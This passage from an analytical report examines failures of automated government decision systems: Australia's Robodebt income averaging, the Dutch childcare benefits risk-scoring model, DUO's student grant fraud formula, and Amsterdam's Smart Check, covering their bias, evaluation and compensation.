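It is less clear whether this persuaded anyone else. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, at first thought the plan required a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the department's officials had dropped that objection by 25 March 2015, when a cabinet committee approved the scheme, because they had come to see the averaging as the same in principle as its earlier use as a last resort. If so, this is a very pure case of familiarity-based fast-tracking. But the Royal Commission had earlier found no basis for concluding that one of the two knew the plan still involved averaging, and the Anti-Corruption Commission's finding draws on private hearings held ten years after the events.

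The proposal Cabinet approved did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected his evidence as untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the matter less clear, since averaging had existed as a last-resort practice, and left open whether anyone had told him about that practice.

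In January 2017, when newspapers were running many stories about false debts, Barry Jackson, the acting head of Human Services, was repeatedly assured that averaging was a longstanding practice, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. He still asked for legal advice, which the department had never obtained on averaging as the scheme used it. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, then had officials stop work on the request. Later that month, Campbell assured staff in an email that the way the department assessed income had not changed.

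Familiarity with averaging only partly explains why the scheme went ahead. One Social Services official recalled finding the plan laughable, and another recalled that it made him want to swear. In February 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two of their colleagues there that the revised plan would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had deliberately deceived them. If Withnell had expected them to accept averaging as routine, he would have had little reason to hide it.

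### The warnings, from 2014 to 2019

A Social Services policy official warned on 7 November 2014 that income averaging did not follow the law, that the debts could be wrong, and that the government could not defend them before a tribunal. On 18 December an in-house lawyer gave a short opinion that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The February 2015 minute to ministers recorded that the law would need to change, but the cabinet proposal a month later stated that no change would be needed.

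Human Services also had numerical evidence. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. According to a planning note from that December, averaging increased debts by 13% overall. An official who looked only at the overall effect might have thought the method a bit too harsh, when nearly every debt it calculated was wrong. The 95% figure does not measure the size of the individual errors, some of which may have been trivial.

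In May and June 2015 the department tested the process on 1,000 recipients and then on another 1,600, with staff doing by hand what the online system would later do. About 60% did not respond, which meant that at full scale most people would have debts based on averages. The manual version of the scheme began on 1 July. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell, but according to an email that November, Withnell had said it would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not tell whether Campbell had heard the results orally instead or whether staff were afraid to deliver bad news. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through it.

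Frontline staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisor and directors in 2016 and emailed Campbell about them in January 2017.

That month the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services first supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When pressed, it handed over the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns in it. In April the Ombudsman reported that the debts raised by the system were accurate based on the information available, and ministers cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman questioned the legality of averaging again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded the office not to mention the issue in a 2019 report.

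Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, were cancelling debts because an average alone cannot prove what someone earned. Human Services corrected each case as the tribunal directed but kept averaging income in other cases. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few outsiders could see the pattern. In mid-2018 one ruling led Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit the practice. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

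Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March 2019, during the first case, Masterton, that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services gathered other evidence and recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, gave similar advice in September. In November the government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

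### How many people, and how much money

Published counts of the people involved range from 125,000 to almost 867,000, largely because they measure different things. The highest is the number of possible overpayments the department first planned to review. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) puts the class action's membership at 648,000, and the Australian Prime Minister's announcement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

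The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts the debts actually raised at A$1.7 billion across 453,000 people, or about A$3,750 each. The Royal Commission counted some 381,000 people who received refunds totalling A$746 million, just under A$2,000 each. The remaining 70,000 or so had presumably not paid anything. The Royal Commission also put the total debts written off at A$1.751 billion. That is so close to the Greens' figure for all debts raised that it probably includes the refunded debts, so it shouldn't be added to the A$746 million in refunds.

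None of these figures counts only false debts, because the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who had been overpaid. The Royal Commission could not establish how many people had owed a significant amount.

Many people first learned of an alleged debt when a debt collector called. The department could also take money from their tax refunds or current benefits. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. By July 2017, the responsible minister knew of at least two such deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor.

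### Bad law or bad statistics?

Robodebt can look like a simple case of officials breaking the law, in which the statistics hardly mattered. The Social Security Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, but the department used averaged income instead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in 2015, unless Parliament changed the law. On that view, a lawyer could have prevented the scheme without checking any calculations, and a government willing to ignore such advice might have done as much damage with any technique.

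But the legal fault and the statistical one are hard to separate. The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could support a debt only with further evidence that the person had earned a steady income, over periods that exactly matched the employer's dates. These are also the conditions in which averaging gives the right answer. Whiteford's report for the Royal Commission measured how often incomes were steady.

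Whiteford analysed government data on people who received benefits between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Among those with earnings, under 3% of people on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, as did around 5% of those on Newstart and the student benefit Austudy, and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. Of those with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over A$200. Within the Newstart taper, an error of A$200 in someone's earnings changes their payment by A$100 to A$120.

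These figures somewhat overstate how badly averaging did, because they test it over a full year and the system often used a shorter period of employment. Even so, the mismatch is so large that it could hardly have surprised anyone who looked. Whiteford notes that in official statistics for 2014, about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Since 1980 Parliament had also amended the law more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. Averaging may therefore have suited recipients in the early 1980s better than those in 2015.

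Parliament could have legalised the method, and the person in the worked example would then have lawfully owed about A$6,400 for income they never had while on benefit. The legal failure explains how the scheme was able to go ahead, but so many of its debts were wrong because averages fit irregular pay poorly.

Cost-cutting and haste also deserve a large share of the blame. The Royal Commission described a powerful drive for savings and intense pressure on officials, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission criticised a rushed and unrealistic timetable. The savings depended on removing the manual checks, so the pressure to save money led directly to the change that made averaging dangerous. The scheme instead cost the government a net A$565 million, a figure the Australian Greens attribute to the Royal Commission.

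### Compensation, accountability and reform

The class action was first settled in November 2020, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. Justice Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but was not persuaded that the government had known it was unlawful, remarking that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. *New robodebt class action settlement*, published by Services Australia, the department's successor, says that about A$112 million reached class members in 2022. About 45% received less than A$100, SBS News reported.

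The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the class had not had in 2021, and the class's lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the full value at A$548.5 million, with the difference covering administration and legal costs (SBS News, *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*). Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026, and the judgment's opening summary calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

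About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of A$3,800 each. In August the litigation funder appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September the government moved to exempt the compensation from tax and benefit income tests (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The bill passed on 17 September (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*).

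Few individuals have faced formal consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, but began an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. It found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and by Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services who had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

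The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. By February 2026 the government had implemented those requiring departments to attach legal advice to budget proposals and to help with the Ombudsman's investigations. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules open to independent experts. It suggested a body to audit such systems.

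An amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, covers a small part of this. Organisations under the Act, including federal agencies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes or substantially assists decisions that significantly affect people. The duty covers computer programs in general, so it would apply to a program that divides income by 26, which a law limited to AI might not cover. It does not require an agency to publish its calculation or check whether the results are right.

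## The risk-scoring model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen, the part of the Dutch tax authority that paid benefits, gave claims for childcare and housing benefit a monthly risk score. It held back the riskiest new claims and changes for a manual check. The score came from logistic regression, which lenders had long used to rate borrowers. A check could end with an order to repay a whole benefit over a minor mistake, even though the model looks much safer than Robodebt's software, which calculated what people supposedly owed, because it only chose which claims an official would check. The people the model picked were disproportionately poor, single or without Dutch citizenship.

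### How small mistakes became large debts

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance. They report their expected income and hours of care, and Toeslagen pays out during the year. It sets the final amount afterwards, when it has all the figures. A family may therefore learn of an error long after spending the money.

Until October 2019 Toeslagen also applied the law very strictly, as the finance ministry told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (December 2021). Parents have to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent had left a small part of that share unpaid, staff could declare the whole claim unjustified and demand all the money back. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parent pays only €900 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate correction would be 90% of the missing €100, or €90, but staff could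 demand the full €9,000.

Parents who couldn't repay at once could ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. The authorities refused the plan if they decided the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which they often did on little evidence or because the debt was large.

Many parents came under scrutiny in groups. A team called CAF investigated childcare providers and other intermediaries suspected of helping people cheat, and Toeslagen could then check the parents who used them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud. Some lost their jobs or homes. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

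### How the model scored a claim

The finance ministry's data protection assessment of the model, *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling GEB* (2021), shows that Toeslagen used logistic regression. Officials and analysts first brainstormed indicators, facts that might point to a wrong claim, and attached them to past claims already labelled right or wrong. A software package split each indicator into ranges and tested how well the ranges separated wrong claims from right ones. A logistic regression then assigned points to each useful range, which produced a scorecard listing the indicators with their points.

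The ministry's list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, contains 42 indicators that the childcare model used at some point between 2014 and 2019. They included the applicant's income, whether the applicant had a partner, how many people were registered at the address, and the number of days between the start of childcare and the application. The housing model had an indicator for rents divisible by 10, probably because a real rent usually includes cents and a round figure may be a guess.

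To score a claim, the software adds up its points. Logistic regression turns the total *s* into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

On an invented scorecard, every claim starts at −3, which gives a risk score of 0.05. A low income adds 1.5 points, having no partner adds 1, applying late adds 1, and living far from the childcare centre adds 0.5. A claim with all four totals 1 and scores 0.73. Suppose not having Dutch citizenship adds another 0.5 points. A claim with no other points rises from 0.05 to 0.08, which is still far too low to attract attention. The claim with the other four rises from 0.73 to 0.82, which could easily put it on the list for checking. The ministry later assured parliament that lack of citizenship could never get a claim selected on its own. That is true of almost any single indicator in a model like this, but lack of citizenship could still have raised the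 scores of many claims enough to get them selected.

The model's scores averaged 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2, according to the ministry's first letter about the model, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (November 2021). Each month Toeslagen sent a team of officials as many of the highest-scoring claims as the team had time for. New applicants whose claims were selected waited up to several months for their first payment. People already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

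The officials saw neither the score nor the reason a file was selected. This probably kept a high score from prejudicing them, but it also weakened human review, the main safeguard. The ministry's assessment relied on that review to notice and correct any unjustified distinction the model made between people, which is hard for an official who doesn't know why a file was selected.

### Was the model well understood?

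People disagree about how opaque the model was. Amnesty calls it a black box with a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked without programmers telling it to. The ministry also called it self-learning, and a 2018 internal memo by Toeslagen describes it as machine learning. But the model was a scorecard based on logistic regression, a technique statisticians know thoroughly, and scorecards are among the easiest predictive models to read.

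In a November 2021 letter, the ministry told parliament that it couldn't hand over the model because software can't simply be converted into readable documents. But according to the assessment published with the letter, staff saved the scorecard as an Excel file. The ministry also argued that it couldn't isolate the effect of one indicator over the years, because the indicators influenced one another and their weights kept changing. That is fair for the whole period, but an analyst with the scorecard could have looked up the points for an indicator in any one version.

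The retraining was less automatic than Amnesty's description suggests. Analysts had to collect new examples and run the software again, and according to the assessment they did not do so very often. But Amnesty is right about everyone outside that small group. Parents could not see the scorecard, and neither could the officials who checked their claims. Even a statistician who fully understood logistic regression could not have predicted whom this model would pick, because that depended on the past claims used to train it.

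### Training on the model's own selections

The first training examples were poor. Toeslagen took some of its examples of wrong claims from a register of suspected fraud. It had few claims that had been checked and found correct, so staff took a group of claims that had not changed for a long time and labelled them all correct without checking. People whose claims never change probably have steadier jobs and households than most, so the model may partly have learned to tell stable lives from unstable ones.

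Later examples came largely from claims that the model itself had selected. Suppose two groups, A and B, both make mistakes in 10% of their claims. An agency starts with 90 wrong claims it happened to find in group A, and 900 claims from group B that nobody has checked but everyone assumes are right. All the wrong claims in these examples come from A, so the model puts group A at the top of the list. Staff check 900 claims from A, find 90 wrong and 810 right, and add them to the examples. A's apparent error rate falls from 100% to 180 out of 990, or 18%. B's stays at zero because nobody has checked its claims, so the next list again consists of people from group A.

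Checking claims at random would expose the problem. If staff checked 100 random claims from B, they would find about 10 wrong. But if the 900 unchecked claims stayed among the examples, B's apparent error rate would rise only to 1%, so the agency would also have to remove the claims it had assumed to be right without checking.

The 2018 memo describes a similar course of events. High scores had become rarer since 2014, and Toeslagen had often taken this as a sign that its checks were deterring fraud. Its analysts tested this by running an older version of the model on the current claims, and it found more high-risk claims than the new version did. The main cause of the decline was therefore the change in the training examples. Toeslagen had trained the model almost entirely on results from known patterns, and as correct claims with those patterns accumulated, the difference between correct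 and incorrect claims in the training data shrank.

Toeslagen took some steps against this. From December 2015 it left out examples from benefit years up to 2013. It also checked some randomly chosen claims, and for 2017 it added a sample of unchecked claims whose final amount had barely differed from the advance. But the random checks must have been few, given what the analysts found in 2018. The analysts proposed checking a fixed number of claims outside the high-risk group in each round, 300 for housing and 150 for childcare. According to the 2021 assessment, staff seldom carried out sample checks because they lacked the time.

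The labels on the checked claims were doubtful too. Toeslagen labelled a claim right or wrong by comparing the benefit before and after the check, but the benefit could also fall because a parent had not sent in the documents or because Toeslagen had failed to record them properly.

The benefits office's own study of how it handled the selected claims, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), suggests that this was common. Of the 100 childcare claims in the study that the model selected and staff then stopped, staff had written to ask for evidence in 92. They got a full reply in 2 and an incomplete reply or none in 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88, although the law required one before they could stop a benefit. The benefits office's method would have counted many of these claims as wrong when it next trained the model, even though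 an unanswered letter does not show that a claim was wrong.

*Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (Belastingdienst, August 2013), the tax authority's case for more checks, reported that the model's hit rate had risen from 30% in April to over 85% in June, and attributed the rise to lessons learned each month. It summed up the policy towards applicants who had to prove their case at a counter as "No show, no money". If applicants who never turned up were counted as hits, part of the rise did not come from better predictions.

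### Citizenship and the thousand highest scores

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and a "no" raised the score. Dutch citizens with a second nationality also counted as Dutch. The ministry said the indicator was included because a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians was in the news while Toeslagen was building the model, and because staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch citizenship. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After hearing Toeslagen's explanation, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

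Toeslagen kept the citizenship indicator in the childcare model until October 2018 and in the housing model until April 2019. By then it carried little weight, because the model had received more and more examples of correct claims from non-citizens. This would be expected if the first examples had exaggerated the difference between citizens and non-citizens, though the ministry thinks better guidance in other languages may also have helped.

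In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, since Toeslagen could have used less intrusive means. The authority fined the finance minister for this in December 2021.

The pattern persisted after the childcare model stopped using citizenship as an indicator. In November 2019, Toeslagen profiled the 1,000 highest childcare scores from a month in 2019 after this change. The ministry reprinted the profile in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, its 2022 analysis of whom the model had selected.

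| Characteristic | 1,000 highest scores | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single parent | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of daycare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| No Dutch citizenship | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| At least three children in childcare | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| Lives more than 10 km from the childcare | 3.8% | 0.9% |

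Non-citizens were still almost five times as common among people with the highest scores as among everyone else. Other indicators can stand in for citizenship. One was the age of a person's citizen service number, which Toeslagen used to work out how long someone had been in the country. The median age of the number was 2 years among people selected over childcare benefit and 28 years among all recipients.

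The people whose claims staff checked between 2015 and 2019 fit the same description. Those selected for childcare benefit checks had an average income of about €15,000, compared with €38,000 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. Among those selected for housing benefit checks, 31% were not Dutch citizens, compared with 7% of all recipients.

These gaps do not prove that the model was biased. People on low incomes get the highest benefits, so mistakes in their claims tend to cost more, and single parents with irregular hours may make more mistakes. An accurate model would then select both groups more often. The ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias. Toeslagen would have needed the true error rate in each group to settle the question, but it had checked too few randomly chosen claims to know it.

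### What Toeslagen evaluated

While the model was in use, Toeslagen staff evaluated how it worked technically, how officials handled the files and how much money the checks brought in. The ministry has conceded that they gave too little thought to the model's purpose and to its output as a whole. The profile of the top 1,000 was produced only because an advisory committee on benefits had asked for it. Toeslagen stopped using the model that same month because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection law, and approved the required assessment in March 2021.

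There is little sign that the model received less review at first because the technique was familiar. Regression was an old technique, but Toeslagen had hardly any experience with such models and no data department of its own. According to the 2018 memo, Toeslagen developed the model in a hurry to detect fraud and in the early years was still working out the process as it went. The data protection assessment listed the model as an innovative use of technology. Haste and inexperience better explain the lack of review.

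Staff became familiar with risk selection later, through using it. The memo warned that it had gone from a special occasion to a standard process, so staff made choices less consciously and were slower to notice problems. This resembles NASA's growing comfort with eroded O-rings more than it resembles a regulator's confidence in a well-known method.

### How much of the harm ran through the model?

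The model selected almost 93,000 claims for a manual check, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials lowered or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. In 2018 the average correction was about €8,750 for a high-risk childcare claim and €1,400 for a housing claim. About 12% of the childcare selections later led to the label of intent or gross negligence, compared with 1% of the housing selections.

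Few people fought these decisions. The 93,000 claims led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. In a sample of 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, 67 people objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded. That success rate suggests that many of the corrections were wrong, but people with a strong case were probably more likely to object, so one can't assume the same rate for everyone else.

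The model selected just over 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 had also been recognised as victims of the scandal by January 2024. Even if Amnesty's "tens of thousands" of falsely accused parents meant only 20,000, 5,500 would be little more than a quarter of them, so most victims probably never had a claim selected by the model. The overlap is also a poor measure of how much harm the model caused, because some of the 5,500 may have been harmed mainly by a group investigation. And because recognition is only for parents harmed over childcare benefit, the figure is little help in estimating harm from the 67,000 housing benefit selections.

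Toeslagen also used the risk score more widely than parliament was first told. In December 2021 the ministry wrote that the model had not been used in the CAF group investigations. It corrected this four months later in another *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (April 2022). Toeslagen had added the score to the files of a screening team that helped decide when to start such investigations. It had also used the score to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies and to look into people flagged over terrorist financing. In 2023 the accounting firm PwC found that sharing scores in joint projects with other agencies had not directly led to benefits being cut or stopped.

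#### The comparison of 2,400 files

In December 2024, the benefits office published its comparison of how officials had treated different groups. Staff who had never worked on the model's selections reviewed 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 that had reached a manual check by another route. Two professors supervised the design and the results.

The office found no sign that people selected by the model got harsher treatment. Officials telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the files the model selected and 83 of the others. They entered 28 people from the model's files and 34 from the others in a fraud register. The main difference to the disadvantage of people the model selected was a flag that sent all of a person's later changes to a manual check. Officials placed it on 233 of the 600 childcare files the model selected and 186 of the other 600.

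For housing benefit, which made up 72% of the model's selections, the comparison is close to useless, as the office largely admits. Officials had checked the people in the other 600 housing files shortly before, so the evidence was often already on file. They had written to ask for evidence in 12 of those cases, compared with 423 of the model's 600.

The childcare comparison is better. The other 600 files there came from a simple rule that selected claims above a certain amount. But the office drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from both groups, so one can compare the steps officials took but not how often each group lost its benefit, which matters more.

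According to an appendix, 146 of the 500 childcare files selected by the model concerned a recognised victim, as did 145 of the 500 selected by amount. These counts exclude files chosen because they belonged to recognised victims. The balanced sampling makes the two groups more alike than they were, so the similar counts shouldn't be taken too literally. Still, they suggest that replacing the regression with a simpler technique would have done little for parents as long as the checks stayed the same.

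#### Amnesty and the parliamentary inquiry

Amnesty's main complaint is about whom the model selected, which the comparison does not address. Amnesty considers the model's use of citizenship to be racial profiling, although it describes the model as a small part of the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reached a similar view in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). According to the benefits office's summary, the inquiry criticised the lack of statistically relevant indicators and of any correction for bias, as well as the spread of unlawfully processed data and scores. It concluded that use of the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

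If every manual check was about equally harsh, being selected for one was itself a serious disadvantage, and the model distributed that disadvantage very unevenly.

The inquiry also thought that the model was originally meant to find errors, and that officials had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. But Toeslagen's analysts wrote in 2018 that the model was built to catch fraud, that this kind of fraud had almost disappeared, and that the model now mostly found honest mistakes. Officials continued to treat the people who made these mistakes as fraudsters.

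The strict reading of the law did more than the model to make the checks ruinous, and would have done so however Toeslagen had chosen the files. There was also considerable pressure to save money. In its 2013 plan for more checks, the tax authority expected to save a net €90 million a year in the long run by refusing 251,000 advances a year, nearly half of them because of risk profiles. To keep the savings estimate cautious, it assumed that only 40% of these applicants would turn out not to be entitled. On that assumption, the plan would have delayed money that was due on about 150,000 applications a year. The model never selected anywhere near that many, but the plan suggests that officials gave little weight to wrongly delayed payments.

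### Compensation

The Dutch government announced a fixed sum for victims in January 2021. Amnesty objected that this ignored individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination by the model. A separate recovery organisation assesses parents' cases and compensates those it recognises as victims of harsh rules or institutional bias in the handling of their case. These include parents whose trouble began when the model selected their claim, but selection alone does not qualify a parent for compensation.

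The ministry said in April 2022 that it was examining whether to compensate people for having been selected. In December 2024 the benefits office still listed this as an open question. It was watching how the tax authority and the student finance agency DUO, whose own fraud check was disputed, handled similar claims.

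## Two later Dutch fraud checks, one unexamined and one tested

The student finance agency DUO and the city of Amsterdam both used risk scores to choose whom to investigate for fraud, as Toeslagen had done with childcare benefit. DUO calculated its scores with a short formula that officials drew up in 2010, and used it for 11 years before anyone measured which groups of students it picked out. Amsterdam trained a machine-learning model, tested it for bias before and during a trial on real applicants, and dropped it the same year.

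### DUO's formula

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home, so a student can gain by falsely registering at another address. After members of parliament asked about this in 2009, DUO's predecessor and a team of fraud investigators in the Twente region drew up a risk profile. They based the criteria on experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an audit that DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. In 2010 officials used data on 934 students to weight the criteria, but they did not document their reasoning.

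From 2012 DUO scored every student who received the larger grant:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₁ depended on the type of education. It was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. A student in basic vocational training therefore scored 50% higher than a research-university student with otherwise identical details. R₂ came from a table of ages and distances from the parents' home, with more points for younger students and shorter distances. R₃ could add points if the student's age differed between DUO's records and the population register.

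Staff then reviewed the list by hand. They skipped some groups, such as couples, single parents and people in student houses, and looked for odd living arrangements, such as a young student registered with relatives. Outside inspectors visited the addresses. If DUO decided that a student really lived at home, it cut the grant and reclaimed the excess. Until late 2022, it also added a standard 50% fine. The process led to about 24,000 home checks, according to PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation for the education ministry. Of the students selected for further investigation, 69% turned out to have done nothing wrong.

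### What DUO evaluated

DUO did collect evidence that its checks worked. It reported their costs and the money recovered to the ministry every year until 2017, and it checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. It found misuse by 3.6% and 3.8% of the students in those samples, compared with 38.9% of the students checked through its normal process in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. Officials saw this roughly tenfold difference as a reason not to change the profile.

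However, the comparison covers the whole process, including the choices staff made by hand, so it can't show how much the formula contributed. When Algorithm Audit used the random samples to test the three main criteria, it found too little support for age and type of education, but some distances from the parents' home predicted misuse. The samples of 387 and 293 students contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, which is too few for firm conclusions about any of the criteria.

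In 2015 the government abolished the grant for new students in higher education, which over time left mostly vocational students in the scheme. DUO considered adapting the profile but decided against it.

Officials also asked more than once whether the checks discriminated. In 2017, as the childcare benefits scandal was emerging, ministry staff reviewed the inputs to DUO's profile, which were age, type of education and distance. They considered these objective and concluded that there could be no discrimination. The ministry later reported in an inventory for parliament that DUO's risk models did not use indicators of origin. Both answers were about the inputs, and neither required anyone to look at which students DUO selected.

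The inputs were still related to origin. Vocational courses have a larger share of students with a migration background than research universities do. Young people with Turkish-Dutch or Moroccan-Dutch parents also tend to live much closer to their parents after leaving home than people without a migration background do.

In February 2010, before DUO started using the profile, documents for the project's steering group recorded that the selection consisted mainly of vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A draft handover document in June listed a possible link between misuse and minority groups as a risk, but a version circulated later that month left it out. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that DUO later claimed it had never received warnings about discrimination, although two lawyers and a student had raised the matter.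 PwC found that the ministry assumed all was well if it heard nothing.

None of this proves that officials reviewed the profile lightly because its arithmetic was simple. They had built it under political pressure to stop abuse, and their reports to the ministry were mostly about money. But people can easily fail to recognize a formula this simple as an algorithm. Even PwC denied in a footnote that any algorithm calculated the scores, a few lines after describing how DUO applied the profile automatically.

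### Measuring who got the visits

In June 2023, journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students accused of misusing the grant, and that 367 of them had a migration background. The minister stopped the risk-based selection, and DUO switched to random checks.

DUO did not record students' migration background, so PwC compared neighbourhoods. It applied a rule of thumb that US government agencies have used since 1978, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's chance of a favourable result is less than 80% of another's. PwC adapted this to the chance of being selected for a check. The selection by hand failed the test because students from neighbourhoods with many migrants were disproportionately likely to get a home visit.

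In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied grouped data on the origins of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used this data to compare students with a non-European migration background (born outside Europe or with a parent who was) with students of Dutch origin. In 2014 the formula rated students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often. Staff picked them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse.

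Manual selection thus roughly tripled the disparity the formula had produced. The auditors found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but the instructions themselves could have had this effect. Staff were told to look for students registered close to their parents, and these students already had high scores for that reason. The table shows the effect in 2014 as multiples of the average.

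| Distance from parents | Risk score | Chance of a home visit |
|---|---|---|
| Same postcode, different address | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| Up to 1 km | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 1–2 km | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Skipping student houses probably widened the gap further, because a disproportionate share of their residents have no migration background.

The ratios of 6.2 and 3.0 also imply that inspectors found misuse more often when they visited students with a non-European background than when they visited students of Dutch origin. Those students may have misused the grant more, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit could not tell why, because the random samples were too small and it had no way to test the visits themselves for bias.

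*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that more than 350,000 students were affected. That figure presumably counts everyone DUO scored, since far fewer were visited.

According to Computable, the Dutch data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because the criteria had no objective justification. The authority also faulted DUO for failing to evaluate how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

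The same month, the education ministry told parliament in *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* that it would reverse every fine and repayment order resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. It expected this to cover about 10,000 students, including some who had deliberately cheated. A court had just thrown out the evidence from a home visit because of the discriminatory selection, and the ministry expected other courts to do the same. It could no longer collect new evidence of where students had lived years before, so the lack of evaluation also led the government to lose its valid cases.

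### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers read every application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to an investigations department, which can request bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that the model could eventually select applications in place of the caseworkers, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

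Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, and published their findings in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model with a separate curve for each characteristic. The curve shows how many points each value adds or subtracts, and the total is the risk score. An official can therefore see why an applicant scored highly, much as with a scorecard, although the computer works out the curves from examples.

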